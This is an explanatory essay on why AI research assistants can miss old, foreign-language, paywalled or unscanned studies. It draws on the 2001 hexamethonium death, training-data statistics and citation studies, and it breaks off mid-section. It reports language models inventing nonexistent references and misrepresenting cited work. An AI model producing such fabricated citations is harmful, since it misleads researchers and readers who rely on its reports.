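# How AI research assistants handle old, non-English, paywalled and undigitized studies

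## How a study reaches an AI-written review, and where it can drop out

An AI research assistant is a product that uses a language model to find, select or summarize scientific studies. Some answer a question in a paragraph with a few references. Others, sold as deep-research tools, plan many web searches on their own and then write a long report. Researchers use both kinds for parts of evidence synthesis, which means gathering all the studies on a question by a stated method and drawing an overall conclusion from them. The strictest common form is the systematic review, in which researchers decide in advance where they will search and which studies will count.

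A study can be hard to reach because it is decades old, written in a language such as Portuguese or Chinese, behind a publisher's paywall, listed in a database by title only, or available only on paper. If an assistant misses these studies more often than others, its reader gets a lopsided account of the evidence, usually with no sign that anything is missing. Researchers were missing such studies long before they had language models, and a well-documented case from 2001 shows how.

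### The hexamethonium search

In the spring of 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old technician at Johns Hopkins University, volunteered for an experiment on how healthy lungs resist asthma. She inhaled hexamethonium, a drug once prescribed for high blood pressure. She died about a month later, on 2 June, as The New York Times (2001) reported. The university's own investigation concluded that the experiment had most likely killed her.

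Physicians had been reporting lung damage from hexamethonium since the 1950s, but the principal investigator, Alkis Togias, missed those reports when he looked for hazards. In *Re: Internet*, a message to a mailing list, Hopkins archivist Stimpert (2001) quoted the Baltimore Sun's account that Togias had searched PubMed, the free medical database, back to "about 1960" and had consulted current textbooks that omitted the 1950s reports. But PubMed's main file, MEDLINE, actually began in 1966, according to Kotzin (2001), a senior librarian at the US National Library of Medicine, which runs PubMed. Records from 1958 to 1965 were in a separate file, OLDMEDLINE, and anyone who wanted earlier papers had to search printed indexes.

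In its letter to Hopkins, the federal agency that investigated the death, the Office for Human Research Protections (2001), found that the evidence was "readily available via routine MEDLINE and Internet database searches" and in recent textbooks of lung pathology. It did not accept the usual explanation, that the database did not go back far enough, as an excuse. Kotzin's own test supports the agency. In December 2001, a search for "hexamethonium" and "lung" across both files returned 159 references, 157 of them from MEDLINE. The MEDLINE results included a 1970 paper on the pulmonary complications of drug therapy and a 1979 paper on pulmonary fibrosis. Both covered harm from hexamethonium, and their reference lists led back to the older reports.

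Hindsight helped Kotzin and the medical librarians, who knew what there was to find. Quint (2001) reports in *The Blame Game* that the librarians quickly found relevant papers in the files Togias had used. Even so, the 1966 cutoff explains only why the earliest papers were hard to find, not why nobody at Hopkins found the ones from the 1970s.

According to a note on an annotated copy of the New York Times story, researchers on a 1978 hexamethonium study remembered after Roche's death that two of their participants had reacted badly. They had left this out of their published paper, so no search could have found this additional warning.

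### Following one paper

Kotzin also found a 1959 article by Petersen, Dodge and Helwig, "Pulmonary changes associated with hexamethonium therapy". Suppose someone now asks an AI assistant whether inhaling hexamethonium is safe. Many steps must succeed before that article can affect the answer.

Someone must first digitize the journal. The digital copy then needs a layer of machine-readable text. A page scan without one is an image, so a word search can't find it until someone uses optical character recognition (OCR) to convert the image into text.

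Next, the article needs a record in an index, a searchable database of records about papers. Coverage of older papers has improved a lot since 2001. The National Library of Medicine's *OLDMEDLINE Data* page lists about 2,011,000 citations from 1946 to 1965, all now searchable through PubMed. But many of these records contain little information. *1966 and all that* (McLellan, 2001) reported that records for older papers had far fewer subject headings, used headings that did not match current terms, and had no abstracts. The library still warns searchers that the missing abstracts affect what a subject search retrieves. Records for papers in other languages can contain even less. In 2009, the library counted about 86,000 foreign-language citations in OLDMEDLINE that lacked even an English title.

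The tool must also be able to open the article. If the publisher charges for access or blocks automated visitors, an assistant usually uses the abstract instead, and the record for a 1959 article may not include one. A coding agent, a model that works on the user's computer with their files and browser sessions, can sometimes open the article through a library subscription when a web product cannot.

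A study can next drop out because of how the query is worded. Kotzin's search for "lung" missed the 1959 article because the indexers had not tagged it with that word, but a search for "pulmonary", which is in its title, found it. Adding "human" to screen out animal studies removed every OLDMEDLINE record, because the library had not required indexers to use that term before 1966. Quint adds that searching the earliest literature required the heading "Methonium Compounds", which few physicians would have thought to type.

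The mismatch is worse for a still older paper, *Studies on the control of hypertension by hyphex* (Morrow, Schroeder and Perry, 1953), which described toxic reactions to a treatment containing hexamethonium. Its PubMed record has no abstract, and neither the title nor the subject terms contain "hexamethonium" or "lung", so a search for those two words will not find it.

AI assistants have an advantage at this point. Many compare a query and a record by meaning, so that "lung" can match "pulmonary", and a language model can add old synonyms that a hurried physician would not think of. Neither method supplies text that the record lacks, so with "hyphex" the assistant has only one obsolete word to work from.

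A matching article can still drop out if it ranks too low, because an assistant may retrieve hundreds of records and read only the top twenty. Ranking formulas can draw on similarity to the query, citation counts and dates, and an old record without an abstract may score poorly on all three. The model then chooses some of the records it reads. Of the two OLDMEDLINE papers in Kotzin's results, one from 1964 mentioned hexamethonium without describing any complications, while one from 1962 gave several examples of breathing trouble caused by the drug. A model that sees only titles has to guess which paper describes complications, though the 1962 title helps because it includes the phrase "hexamethonium lung".

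Last, the answer has to give the article due weight. A summary can mention a report of lung damage in passing and then reassure the reader with newer, cleaner studies. The Hopkins protocol relied on four reports of a total of 20 people who had inhaled the drug without apparent harm. The university's investigators later judged that this evidence was not enough to be confident the drug was safe, and the Office for Human Research Protections agreed.

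Small handicaps add up over eight steps. If a paper has a 95% chance of passing each one, and the steps are independent, it reaches the answer with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. At 85% per step, the probability is 0.85⁸, or about 27%. Real steps are not independent, because the same defect can affect several of them. A missing abstract makes a paper less likely to match the query, rank well and be selected by the model, so one defect in a record made sixty years ago can cause most of the paper's disadvantage.

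### Memory and search

Everything so far concerns live search, in which the assistant sends a query to an index or the web and reads the results. A study can also enter an answer through model memory, which is what the model can produce from training alone.

A model can recall a finding even if the original paper was not in its training text. It may have learned of the link between hexamethonium and lung damage from a 1970s review, or from any of the many articles about Ellen Roche. Memory can therefore supply a finding that no search query would return, but it is less reliable for sources. A model learns little about a report that only a handful of later authors cited, and when writing from memory it may give the wrong year or attribute the finding to a paper that does not exist. Live search at least produces a record that the reader can check.

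Most current assistants combine search with what the model remembers from training. Memory influences both the search terms and which results look relevant. This complicates testing, because an assistant that appears to find an old paper by searching may have remembered it. The risk is greatest when the test uses a famous published review, since the model may have been trained on its whole reference list.

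### Counting what gets lost

Researchers usually measure losses against a benchmark review, a finished human review whose list of included studies is treated as the correct result. Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of the relevant studies that a search finds. Precision is the share of the search results that are relevant.

In an invented example, a benchmark review lists 200 studies, 20 of them from before 1990. An assistant returns 440 papers, 176 of which are on the list, so its precision is 40% (176/440) and its recall is 88% (176/200). Many reviewers would be happy with that recall, but it differs between the older and newer studies.

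| Studies | On the list | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 or later | 180 | 171 | 95% |
| Before 1990 | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| All | 200 | 176 | 88% |

The assistant missed three quarters of the old papers, but its overall recall was still 88% because old papers made up only a tenth of the total (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 25% = 88%). If it had missed every old paper, overall recall would still have been 85.5%.

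The recall ratio measures the gap by dividing recall for the group that may be at a disadvantage by recall for a comparison group. Here it is 0.25/0.95, or about 0.26. A value below 1 means that the assistant misses the first group more often. A ratio of 1 doesn't mean the search is good, since an assistant that finds only 30% of the old papers and 30% of the new ones also scores 1. The ratio is also unstable for small groups. With 20 old papers, each one found or missed changes their recall by five percentage points, and a real review may include only four old papers.

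### Underweight compared with what?

To say that an assistant underweights old studies is to compare it with something, and the choice of comparison can reverse the verdict.

This example uses the same invented assistant and assumes that the list of 200 relevant studies is complete. Old papers make up 10% of the relevant studies but under 3% of what the assistant found (5 of 176), so it clearly underweights them relative to all relevant studies. If a human team searching the same topic separately had found 150 of the 200, including 4 of the old ones, its recall for old papers would be 20% and its recall ratio about 0.25. The assistant would then do slightly better than the people it might replace. If only 2% of the relevant studies that scientists in this field cite in their ordinary papers date from before 1990, the assistant leans towards old work by that standard.

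All three verdicts are correct, and they answer different questions. A patient, or a committee approving a drug trial, needs to know about all the relevant studies, including any that people would also have missed. A research group deciding whether to have an AI do its searches should mainly compare it with a human team. Human citations are the right comparison for testing whether models have inherited or exaggerated the habits of the scientists whose papers they were trained on.

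A complete list of relevant studies is the hardest baseline to get. Researchers approximate it by pooling several searches, following reference lists and writing to specialists, but they can never be sure they have found everything. Most tests therefore use a benchmark review, which records what one human team found and accepted. If that team accepted only studies in English, finding a relevant study in Chinese lowers the assistant's measured precision.

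### When a lost study matters

A finished review doesn't show whether a missing study never appeared in the search results or appeared and went unused. Telling the two apart requires a log of what the assistant retrieved, so a test that checks only the final reference list can't do it. The two problems also need different fixes. Better indexes, more search terms, queries in other languages or a library login can help the assistant find studies that its search missed. They don't help if the assistant retrieved a paper and passed over it, or cited it but ignored its content, because those failures come from how the model selects and summarizes.

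Whether the loss would have changed the conclusion is a separate question. Many systematic reviews end in a weighted average of the results, with larger and more precise studies counting for more. If the lost studies would have carried a share *s* of the total weight, adding them back moves the average by *s* times the difference between their average result and that of the studies already included. For example, if the included studies show a drug lowering a symptom score by 10 points, and the lost ones, with 3% of the weight, show no effect, the corrected average is 9.7 points. An assistant could therefore have a very low recall ratio for old papers and still get nearly the right average.

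Questions about rare harm are different because answering them doesn't involve averaging results across studies. The Hopkins investigators needed to know whether hexamethonium had ever damaged a patient's lungs, and any one of the reports from 1959, 1962, 1970 or 1979 would have been reason to stop and look further.

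## What training text contains, by language, date and digitization

A model can describe the hexamethonium reports of the 1950s from memory only if its training text contained them or later writing about them. Outsiders can't check this for the best-known models because the leading laboratories don't publish their training text. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examines what developers disclose from one model release to the next, including whether they give the size of the training data and its mix of languages and subjects. A few groups do give these details, and their collections are the best public guide to what the others probably use.

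Most of these collections start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit foundation extends every month or two.

### English and everything else

English is the main language of 42.1% of the pages in Common Crawl, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Russian accounts for 6.5%, German for 5.7% and Arabic for 0.7%. About 18% of the world's people speak English.

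Common Crawl uses software that detects up to three languages on a page, but its language figures count each page only under its main language, which hides how many pages mix languages. In a sample of the August 2026 crawl, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that 35.9% of pages were only in English, 37.3% were only in other languages, and 25.0% were bilingual. These figures are compatible with Common Crawl's if English is the main language on some of the bilingual pages.

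When developers select training text from the web, they often favour English further. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* found that English datasets account for 57% of the volume on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI datasets, and that multilingual datasets that include English add another 30%. For its open model Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, kept only web pages that contained English text, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

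The Swiss open model Apertus, by contrast, draws on FineWeb-2, a collection of web pages in languages other than English. *Apertus* (2025) reports that 13.3% of the collection's documents are in Russian, 12.7% in Mandarin Chinese, 9.4% in German, 8.9% in Spanish, 8.2% in Japanese and only 1.3% in Arabic. For twenty of the languages with the most text, the developers kept only the top 10% or the top third of documents by quality score.

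These figures are shares of web pages, and most web pages aren't science. A language can be common on shopping sites and rare in journals, or the other way round, so they don't give the share of scientific literature that a model saw in each language.

### How papers get selected

Olmo 3's main training mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Web pages supply 76.1% of them. PDFs from a crawl aimed at academic sites supply 13.6%, or 805 billion tokens from 83.8 million documents. Papers from the preprint server arXiv add another 0.86%.

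The institute's crawler started from academic sites and paper repositories. Its developers set it to respect site owners' rules about automated visitors and not to bypass paywalls. It gathered 238 million different PDFs. Where a file had machine-readable text, the developers kept it only if it was in English. They also removed spam and files that their software could not convert cleanly, which left 160 million. Removing near-duplicates and documents with private information reduced the number to 148 million. Finally, they dropped the remaining non-English documents and any that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. This left 108 million documents, or 45% of those crawled.

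The rule about tables and numbers could matter a good deal for evidence synthesis, though its effect is less obvious than that of the paywall and language rules. Long tables of numbers are poor material for teaching a model to write, but many papers use them to report the measurements that a reviewer needs.

A missing text layer is now less of an obstacle. The developers converted their PDFs with olmOCR, a model that reads images of pages. *olmOCR* (2025) reports a cost of less than $190 per million pages. Long documents are more of a problem for anyone who relies on Common Crawl's copies, because the archive stores only the beginning of a large file. For years it cut files off at 1 MiB, about a million bytes, which is enough for a web page but not for a doctoral thesis.

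Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, measured how much text was lost to Common Crawl's file-size limit, using a 2021 crawl of 7.9 million PDFs for which complete copies also exist. The limit truncated 23% of the documents, which held 63% of the text. Truncated PDFs often can't be opened, and two widely used programs recovered only 1.4% and 11.4% of the text in the damaged files. The programs therefore failed to recover between 55% and 62% of all the text in the collection. Common Crawl raised the limit to 5 MiB in March 2025. On the same files, the new limit would still have truncated documents holding 30% of the text.

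Old scans probably do worse than these figures suggest. A scanned page takes up far more space than typed text, so a scanned report reaches the limit sooner. Foppiano also used text counts made without OCR, so a scan with no text layer counted as having no text, and losing it added nothing to the total.

Developers can recover some truncated PDFs by downloading them again from the original websites. The FinePDFs team, which built the largest public collection made entirely from PDFs, recovered 53.5% of its truncated files this way and sent 369 million of its 1.29 billion files to OCR. The resulting collection contains 475 million documents in 1,733 languages, or about 3 trillion tokens, according to *EngGPT2* (2026).

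For smaller languages, developers usually have to collect the text themselves. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes how the developers of a Slovene model ran OCR on final theses from Slovenia's three leading universities, using only those published between 2019 and 2024. They also redid the OCR on a larger set of documents because the existing OCR text was old and full of errors.

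Dates are harder to establish than languages, because a web archive records when a crawler copied a page, and the text may have been written decades earlier. Gebhart and Funk (2026) faced this problem in *SciTBERT*, where they wanted a series of models, each trained only on text that existed by a given year. They could date scientific papers by year of publication, but had to date web pages by the year of the crawl, and their usable crawls began in 2013. By that method, a 1959 article posted online in 2018 counts as text from 2018.

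### A million Harvard books

Scanned library books come with dates. In June 2025 the Institutional Data Initiative at Harvard Law School Library released Institutional Books 1.0, a collection of Harvard Library volumes that Google had scanned since 2006. It contains 983,004 volumes and 242 billion tokens of text (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025). That is about 4% as many tokens as Olmo 3's main training mix.

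Their figures for language and date cover the full scanning list of 1,075,899 volumes, including some they could not release. English accounts for 47% of the volumes, German for 15%, French for 13%, Italian for 4% and Spanish for 3%. German's share is much larger than on the web, while Russian's, at 1.4%, is much smaller. Chinese accounts for 0.6%. The software identified a main language for each volume and found 254 in total, but most of the collection is in English, other Western European languages or Latin.

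The catalogue gives a usable date for 729,604 volumes, and 89% of those appeared between 1820 and 1919. After that the numbers collapse.

| Decade of publication | Volumes |
|---|---|
| 1880s | 88,436 |
| 1890s | 107,367 |
| 1900s | 131,338 |
| 1910s | 66,737 |
| 1920s | 22,601 |
| 1930s | 4,960 |
| 1940s | 4,349 |
| 1950s | 3,274 |
| 1960s | 2,735 |
| 1970s | 3,057 |
| 1980s | 2,433 |

Copyright explains most of this drop. US copyright on mid-twentieth-century books can last 95 years, and almost all the books in the scanned collection are older. Cargnelutti and colleagues checked each volume against the rights database of HathiTrust, a shared digital library, and found that 91% were out of copyright or free to use, while fewer than 2% were known to be in copyright. The rights status of most of the others was unknown.

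The collection is a useful addition for the history of science. The team's topic software labelled about 120,000 volumes as science and 35,000 as medicine, and much of this material would be hard to find on an ordinary website. But most of the studies that reviewers have trouble finding are more recent than most of these volumes. Only 20,808 of the dated volumes, or 3%, come from the 1930s to the 1980s. The 1959 article on hexamethonium dates from this period, so it is not yet in the public domain and was not created digitally.

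Format matters as well as date. The team left periodicals out of the date count because the catalogue gives a journal's whole lifespan, not the year of each volume. The collection contains some old journals, but the table doesn't show how many. Copyright excludes most journal volumes, published reports and theses from the later twentieth century. If a university holds the only copy of a typed thesis, it may never have been scanned.

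The text is of decent quality on average. Google's own OCR score averages 88 out of 100, and a second program gave almost the same average, though both varied a lot between volumes. These scores estimate how much the output looks like real text, not the percentage of words that are correct. As with Olmo 3, tables are a problem. When the team looked for English volumes whose text would be hard for a model to process, they found books consisting mainly of tables, graphs and sheet music.

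Better OCR could fix part of that. The collection has 394 million scanned pages, and a developer could convert them all to text again for about $75,000 at olmOCR's price. Scanning more books and getting permission to use them cost far more.

There is no public information on whether commercial models were trained on these books. The first release came with a licence that forbids commercial use, but Harvard Law School's *Food for AI thought and the library initiative improving AI's digital diet* reported more than 45,000 downloads.

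### Unscanned print and private collections

The amount of print that nobody has scanned is uncertain. Calculations usually start from Google's 2010 estimate that the world had about 130 million different books. In 2019 the company announced that it had scanned more than 40 million. By these figures, Google had scanned at most about a third.

That figure is very rough. The first number is sixteen years old and omits books published since. It also includes different editions as separate books, while the second number may include several copies of the same book. Other organizations have scanned books that Google has not. Neither number covers journals, theses or technical reports, where most scientific studies appear. Scanned books are also not always available to others. For example, Google can search the full text of a 1960s textbook that outside developers are not allowed to download.

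Records of a library's scanned books can overstate how many are available. Google's records listed 70,922 Harvard volumes, nearly 7% of the total, that Cargnelutti and colleagues could not retrieve. They suspect that staff entered the catalogue details for at least some of these in advance and that the books were never scanned.

Commercial laboratories can fill some of these gaps in ways that open projects can't, such as by paying for access. In 2024 Informa, which owns the journal publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal giving Microsoft access to some of its content, and the publisher Wiley also reported selling content for AI training. Publishers like these hold journal archives going back to the nineteenth century. A licence could therefore supply the paywalled papers that Olmo 3's crawler skipped, but the announcements did not list the journals and years involved.

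Another way is to buy books and scan them. In a June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case brought by authors, Judge William Alsup wrote that Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, many of them used. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. The company had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books.

Institutional Books lacks books still in copyright, so a commercial model trained on scanned copies of bought books may cover the middle of the twentieth century much better than you would expect from the open collections. Scanning books adds less to a model's coverage of journal articles, although textbooks and handbooks often report the articles' findings. The open collections are therefore a better guide to what text is easy to obtain than to what any particular commercial model has trained on.

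### From repetition to memory

During training, a model predicts the next token in a text, and the training software adjusts the model slightly after each batch of predictions. A single appearance of a paper's title usually has little effect, but if the title appears in hundreds of reference lists, the effects add up until the model can produce the title unprompted.

Developers remove duplicate text, but this doesn't affect references repeated across articles. The Olmo 3 team removed whole web pages that were copies or near-copies, then removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more. A single reference is usually much shorter than that, so it can remain in every article that cites the work.

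Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested how closely a model's recall of papers tracks how often they are cited. Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which could not search, for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics, and told it to leave a field blank if it was unsure. Niimi looked up all 100 references in Google Scholar and found that 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

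Niimi scored each reference 2 if it was correct, 1 if it was partly correct and 0 if it was invented. References with more than the median of 818 citations averaged 1.245, and the others averaged 0.725. This gap overstates the effect of citation count because the averages cover all 100 references, including 17 invented ones, which cannot have been cited and presumably fell in the lower group. Without them, the lower group's average would be about 1.09.

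A second comparison avoids this problem because it uses only papers that exist. For 81 of them, Niimi measured how similar the model's reference was to the real one and compared that with the logarithm of the paper's citation count. The correlation was 0.75. On a scale running from the worst match in the sample (0) to the best (1), the fitted curve for a paper with *c* citations is

similarity = 1 / (1 + e^(2.360 − 0.523 ln *c*))

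This gives about 0.24 for a paper with 10 citations, 0.5 for one with 90 and 0.78 for one with 1,000. The curve rises gradually, and its midpoint of 90 citations would move if the worst match in the sample were different, although Niimi treats 90 as the point where the model starts to shift from making up a plausible reference to remembering a real one.

Niimi saw nearly perfect references begin to cluster at the other threshold, about 1,200 citations, but the model still made errors above it. It gave the wrong year and venue for the original paper on retrieval-augmented generation (combining a model with search), which had 12,218 citations. In another case, with 19,612 citations, it seems to have merged several papers with similar titles into one that doesn't exist.

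The model's references gave titles and first authors more accurately as a paper's citations rose, but co-authors and journal names were mostly wrong until a paper had around 1,000 citations. The accuracy of the publication year had almost no correlation with citations (0.04). Niimi suggests that the model guesses a likely year from the topic, so anyone measuring the age of references written from memory has to look up the real dates.

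The experiment is small and covers one model, one field and one language. The model was asked for recent papers and chose which ones to name, so the results don't show how often it would recall a given paper with 20 citations, let alone one from 1959. GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, but Niimi points to a larger test, of 1,000 references, in which the newer GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also invented papers.

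Niimi cites work by Kandpal and colleagues, who found that models also answer factual questions more accurately when more documents in the training text bear on the answer. Models could therefore be more accurate about an important result from an obscure paper, such as the 1959 hexamethonium report, if enough reviews and news stories repeat the finding.

### What this leaves open about search

Arabic makes up 0.7% of the web archive, but an assistant that searches won't necessarily miss Arabic studies. It gets its papers from an index, which may cover them much better or much worse than the training text does. A model could write a good query in Arabic while remembering very little of the Arabic literature, because writing the query takes far less knowledge. A model might also have trained on every paper in a field and still return few of them, because its index doesn't list them.

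Training text can still affect a search less directly, by influencing the model's search terms and the software that ranks results. Many search tools use an encoder, a model that turns each document into a list of numbers so that a computer can compare documents by meaning. Gebhart and Funk built encoders of this type. They filtered their papers and web text to English, and later trained the encoders on citations using only papers with both a title and an abstract. That later stage could not have included the many older PubMed records without abstracts.

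This doesn't prove that such an encoder ranks those records badly. A direct test would ask one assistant the same questions with search on and then off, and compare the recall ratios for old or non-English studies. If the ratio were low only with search off, the weakness would be in what the model learned in training, and users could avoid it by always searching. If it were low both times, search would not be making up for what the model never learned. This could well happen with papers that have few citations, because a model is less likely to recall them and a search engine that counts citations will also rank them lower.

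## Whether models cite newer or older work than people do

An assistant that cites newer papers than a scientist would choose can miss old studies even when its index lists them. Three large studies have tested whether models favor newer work, and their main results disagree. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o suggest references for 10,000 published papers, and its suggestions were more recent than the papers' own references. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models fill the gaps. The models chose older work than the papers had originally cited. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that scientists cited slightly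 newer work after they started using models.

These results conflict less than they seem to. GPT-4o's suggestions were recent mainly because so many of them were papers that don't exist, and the six models were tested on a very fast-moving field and had no information about its latest papers. The more consistent result from the two tests of memory is that models name papers that are much more famous than the ones people name.

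### How old people's references are

A citation's reference age is the number of years between the publication of the cited work and the citing work. Long before language models existed, researchers argued about whether computers had lowered reference ages.

*Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (Evans, 2008) used a database of 34 million articles, their citations from 1945 to 2005, and the dates when journals went online. As more journal issues came online, researchers cited newer articles and concentrated their citations on fewer articles and journals. Evans suspected that searching online made it easier to avoid older literature than browsing print did, and that hyperlinks led researchers quickly to the prevailing opinion. In a University of Chicago press release, *Electronic Research Publications* (2008), Evans warned that findings that don't get attention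 very soon "will be forgotten more quickly than ever before".

Larivière, Gingras and Archambault replied within months in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (2008). They found that the share of papers nobody cites was falling and that citations were becoming less concentrated. They also pointed to earlier evidence that researchers were citing increasingly old literature.

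Google Scholar's own team later agreed in *On the Shoulders of Giants* (Verstak, Acharya and colleagues, 2014), which counted citations from English-language journals and conferences in 261 subjects. In 2013, 36% of citations went to articles at least ten years old, up from about 28% in 1990, and 13% went to articles at least twenty years old. The share going to older articles grew about twice as much in 2002–2013, when most journals digitized their archives, as in 1990–2001. The team found no evidence that putting articles online had reduced citations to older ones.

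Google had an interest in this result, but Martín-Martín, Orduña-Malea and colleagues (2015), in *Reviving the past*, got very similar results with a different data source. Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and Ayllón (2016), in *Back to the past*, suggested that Google Scholar was partly causing the trend, because Google Scholar favours highly cited documents and many users look only at the first page of results. If so, a search engine can lead people to cite older work without helping obscure old papers.

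The growing share of citations to older papers also doesn't show what happens to any particular old paper. Singh, Sarkar and colleagues (2015), in *Sic Transit Gloria Manuscriptum*, confirmed Google's trend in computer science, but showed that it came from the growing number of papers old enough to count. When they followed a fixed group of papers, its share of citations fell. Computer science papers from 1971–1980 received 70.5% of the field's citations in that decade, 29.2% in the next, then 6.4% and 2.8%. *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* (2023) describes the continuing debate. Singh and colleagues' result matters most for a search like the one for hexamethonium, because more citations to ten-year-old papers don't help a report from 1959 if authors cite papers from the 1950s less and less.

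### The reference-age gap

To compare a model with people, take a paper published in year *T*. Suppose its authors cited works from years *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, and a model suggests works from years *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on. The reference-age gap is

*G* = median(*T* − *mᵢ*) − median(*T* − *hⱼ*)

The gap is positive if the model cites older work than the authors did and negative if it cites newer work. Researchers usually calculate a gap for each paper and then average across papers. Some use means instead of medians.

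The age gap between the papers a model cites and those people cite depends on the people as much as on the model. For example, a hypothetical model might suggest papers with a median age of six years in every subject, perhaps because the papers it retains from training are mostly ones that have had a few years to become well known.

In the humanities, Verstak and colleagues found that 51% of citations in 2013 went to articles at least ten years old, so the median age was about ten years. Papers on reward models, which score another model's answers during training, cite much newer work. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) found that 62.2% of their citations went to work less than two years old, so the median age was under two years.

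| Subject | People's median | Model's median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | about 10 years | 6 years | about −4 years |
| Reward models | under 2 years | 6 years | more than +4 years |

The same model looks strongly biased towards new work when the topic is in the humanities and towards old work when the topic is reward models. The direction of this apparent bias can change even within one field. In 2025, papers on metrics for evaluating language software cited work 5.0 years old on average, while papers on reward models cited work 3.6 years old on average. A model whose references always averaged 4.3 years old would cite work 0.7 years newer than the metrics papers did and 0.7 years older than the reward-model papers did.

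Two reference lists can also have the same median age but differ in how many old works they include. Suppose people cite works aged 2, 5, 10, 30 and 50 years, and a model cites works aged 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Both medians are ten, but the model cites nothing older than 12 years. Comparing the share of references above a chosen age, as well as the medians, would reveal this difference.

### GPT-4o's references from memory

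An earlier paper by Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, studied references that GPT-4 suggested for papers at four leading AI conferences. The GPT-4o experiment extended this work to the rest of science and the humanities.

Algaba and colleagues drew their 10,000 papers at random from 17.5 million published in highly ranked journals between 1999 and 2021. For each, they gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked for as many relevant references as the paper had. The model could not search. The papers' own lists contained 274,951 references, and GPT-4o returned 274,497.

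To find out which of these references were real, the researchers used software to search for each title in SciSciNet, a database of 133.5 million papers. A reference passed if its best match had a title more than 90% similar and author names more than 50% similar, and 116,939 references, or 43%, did. The researchers then checked 100 references by hand. All 42 that had passed existed, but so did five of the 58 that had failed. The true share is therefore probably a little under half.

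That share stayed between 40% and 50% whatever year the starting paper came from. It was higher in the humanities and social sciences than in medicine, engineering and the natural sciences. The age of the references explains part of this difference, because the humanities and social sciences tend to cite older work, and GPT-4o's references were more likely to be real if they had older dates.

GPT-4o's references were significantly more recent overall than the authors' own, but the difference came from the references it invented. Its real references had the same median year as the authors'. Despite the equal medians, GPT-4o's real references included fewer works from before 2000 than the authors' did, more from 2000 to 2012, and fewer from the most recent years.

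The difference in citation rank was much larger. More than 60% of the real references were among the top 1% most cited papers of their field and year, over twice the rate for the authors' own references. About 90% were in the top 10%. The rankings compare papers from the same year, so this difference isn't simply due to older papers having had more time to collect citations.

Well-cited work tends to attract more citations. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, a name Robert Merton introduced in 1968. Scientists can produce it by copying references from each other or by trusting papers that others have cited. A model without search can produce it because it remembers often-cited papers best. Memory may not be the whole explanation, since Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, found that models favour a shared set of papers even when experimenters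 show them the candidates and hide the citation counts.

This comparison may be unfair, because GPT-4o's real references include only those it reproduced correctly, while the authors' lists include their obscure references too. Algaba and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-4o's real suggestions for each paper with an equal number of the paper's most cited references. GPT-4o's were still more highly cited in most fields, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in medicine, history, philosophy, geography or geology.

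Only 8.8% of GPT-4o's real references were in the starting paper's own list, so it was not simply reproducing that list. Its real references were still about as close to the paper's subject as the paper's own were. GPT-4o gave 28.7% of its real references for more than one paper.

OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4o, and research in this area often covers models that are no longer current. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) found that in 1,845 published comparisons of language models, the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared. However, some newer models still invent references.

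### Invented references have recent dates

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models from different companies for references in 40 areas of computer science. They extracted 331,809 references from the answers and checked each title against bibliographic databases and the web. About half did not match any known work closely enough. This unmatched share ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for a small Tencent model, and was 51% for GPT-5. The team checked 400 of the rejected references by hand and agreed with the software on 392.

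The share of references that were invented rose steadily with the date on the reference, from 27.6% for 2000 to 98.75% for 2025. One likely reason is that newer papers have had less time to collect the citations that help models recall them. Another is that models can't recall papers published after their training text ends, and without search can only guess at them. Xu and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they let the models search online.

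Recent references are more likely to be invented than older ones, which affects every comparison of reference ages. If researchers count all the references a model writes, the invented ones overstate how much it draws on recent work. If they count only confirmed references, they remove a much larger share of the recent ones. In Xu and colleagues' data, a reference dated 2000 had a 72.4% chance of being real, and one dated 2025 had a 1.25% chance. Counting only real papers would therefore keep references dated 2000 at about 58 times the rate of those dated 2025.

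The filter matters less for a model that rarely invents references, and these figures combine such models with ones that invent many. It also matters less to a careful reader, who will discard the invented references anyway. GPT-4o's apparent recency disappears without them.

### Filling in masked citations

Liu and colleagues gave models a task closer to writing. They took 1,746 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2025 and removed every sentence that contained a citation, one at a time. For each missing sentence, they gave the model the sentences before and after it, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works the sentence had cited. The model had to write a replacement sentence and name that number of real papers. The removed sentences totaled 63,944 and contained 132,913 citations.

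One of these papers cited a 2024 study to argue that language models lack a working theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. In the same place, GPT-5.1 made the opposite point, that models can show something like theory of mind, and cited a 2023 paper better known for a bolder claim.

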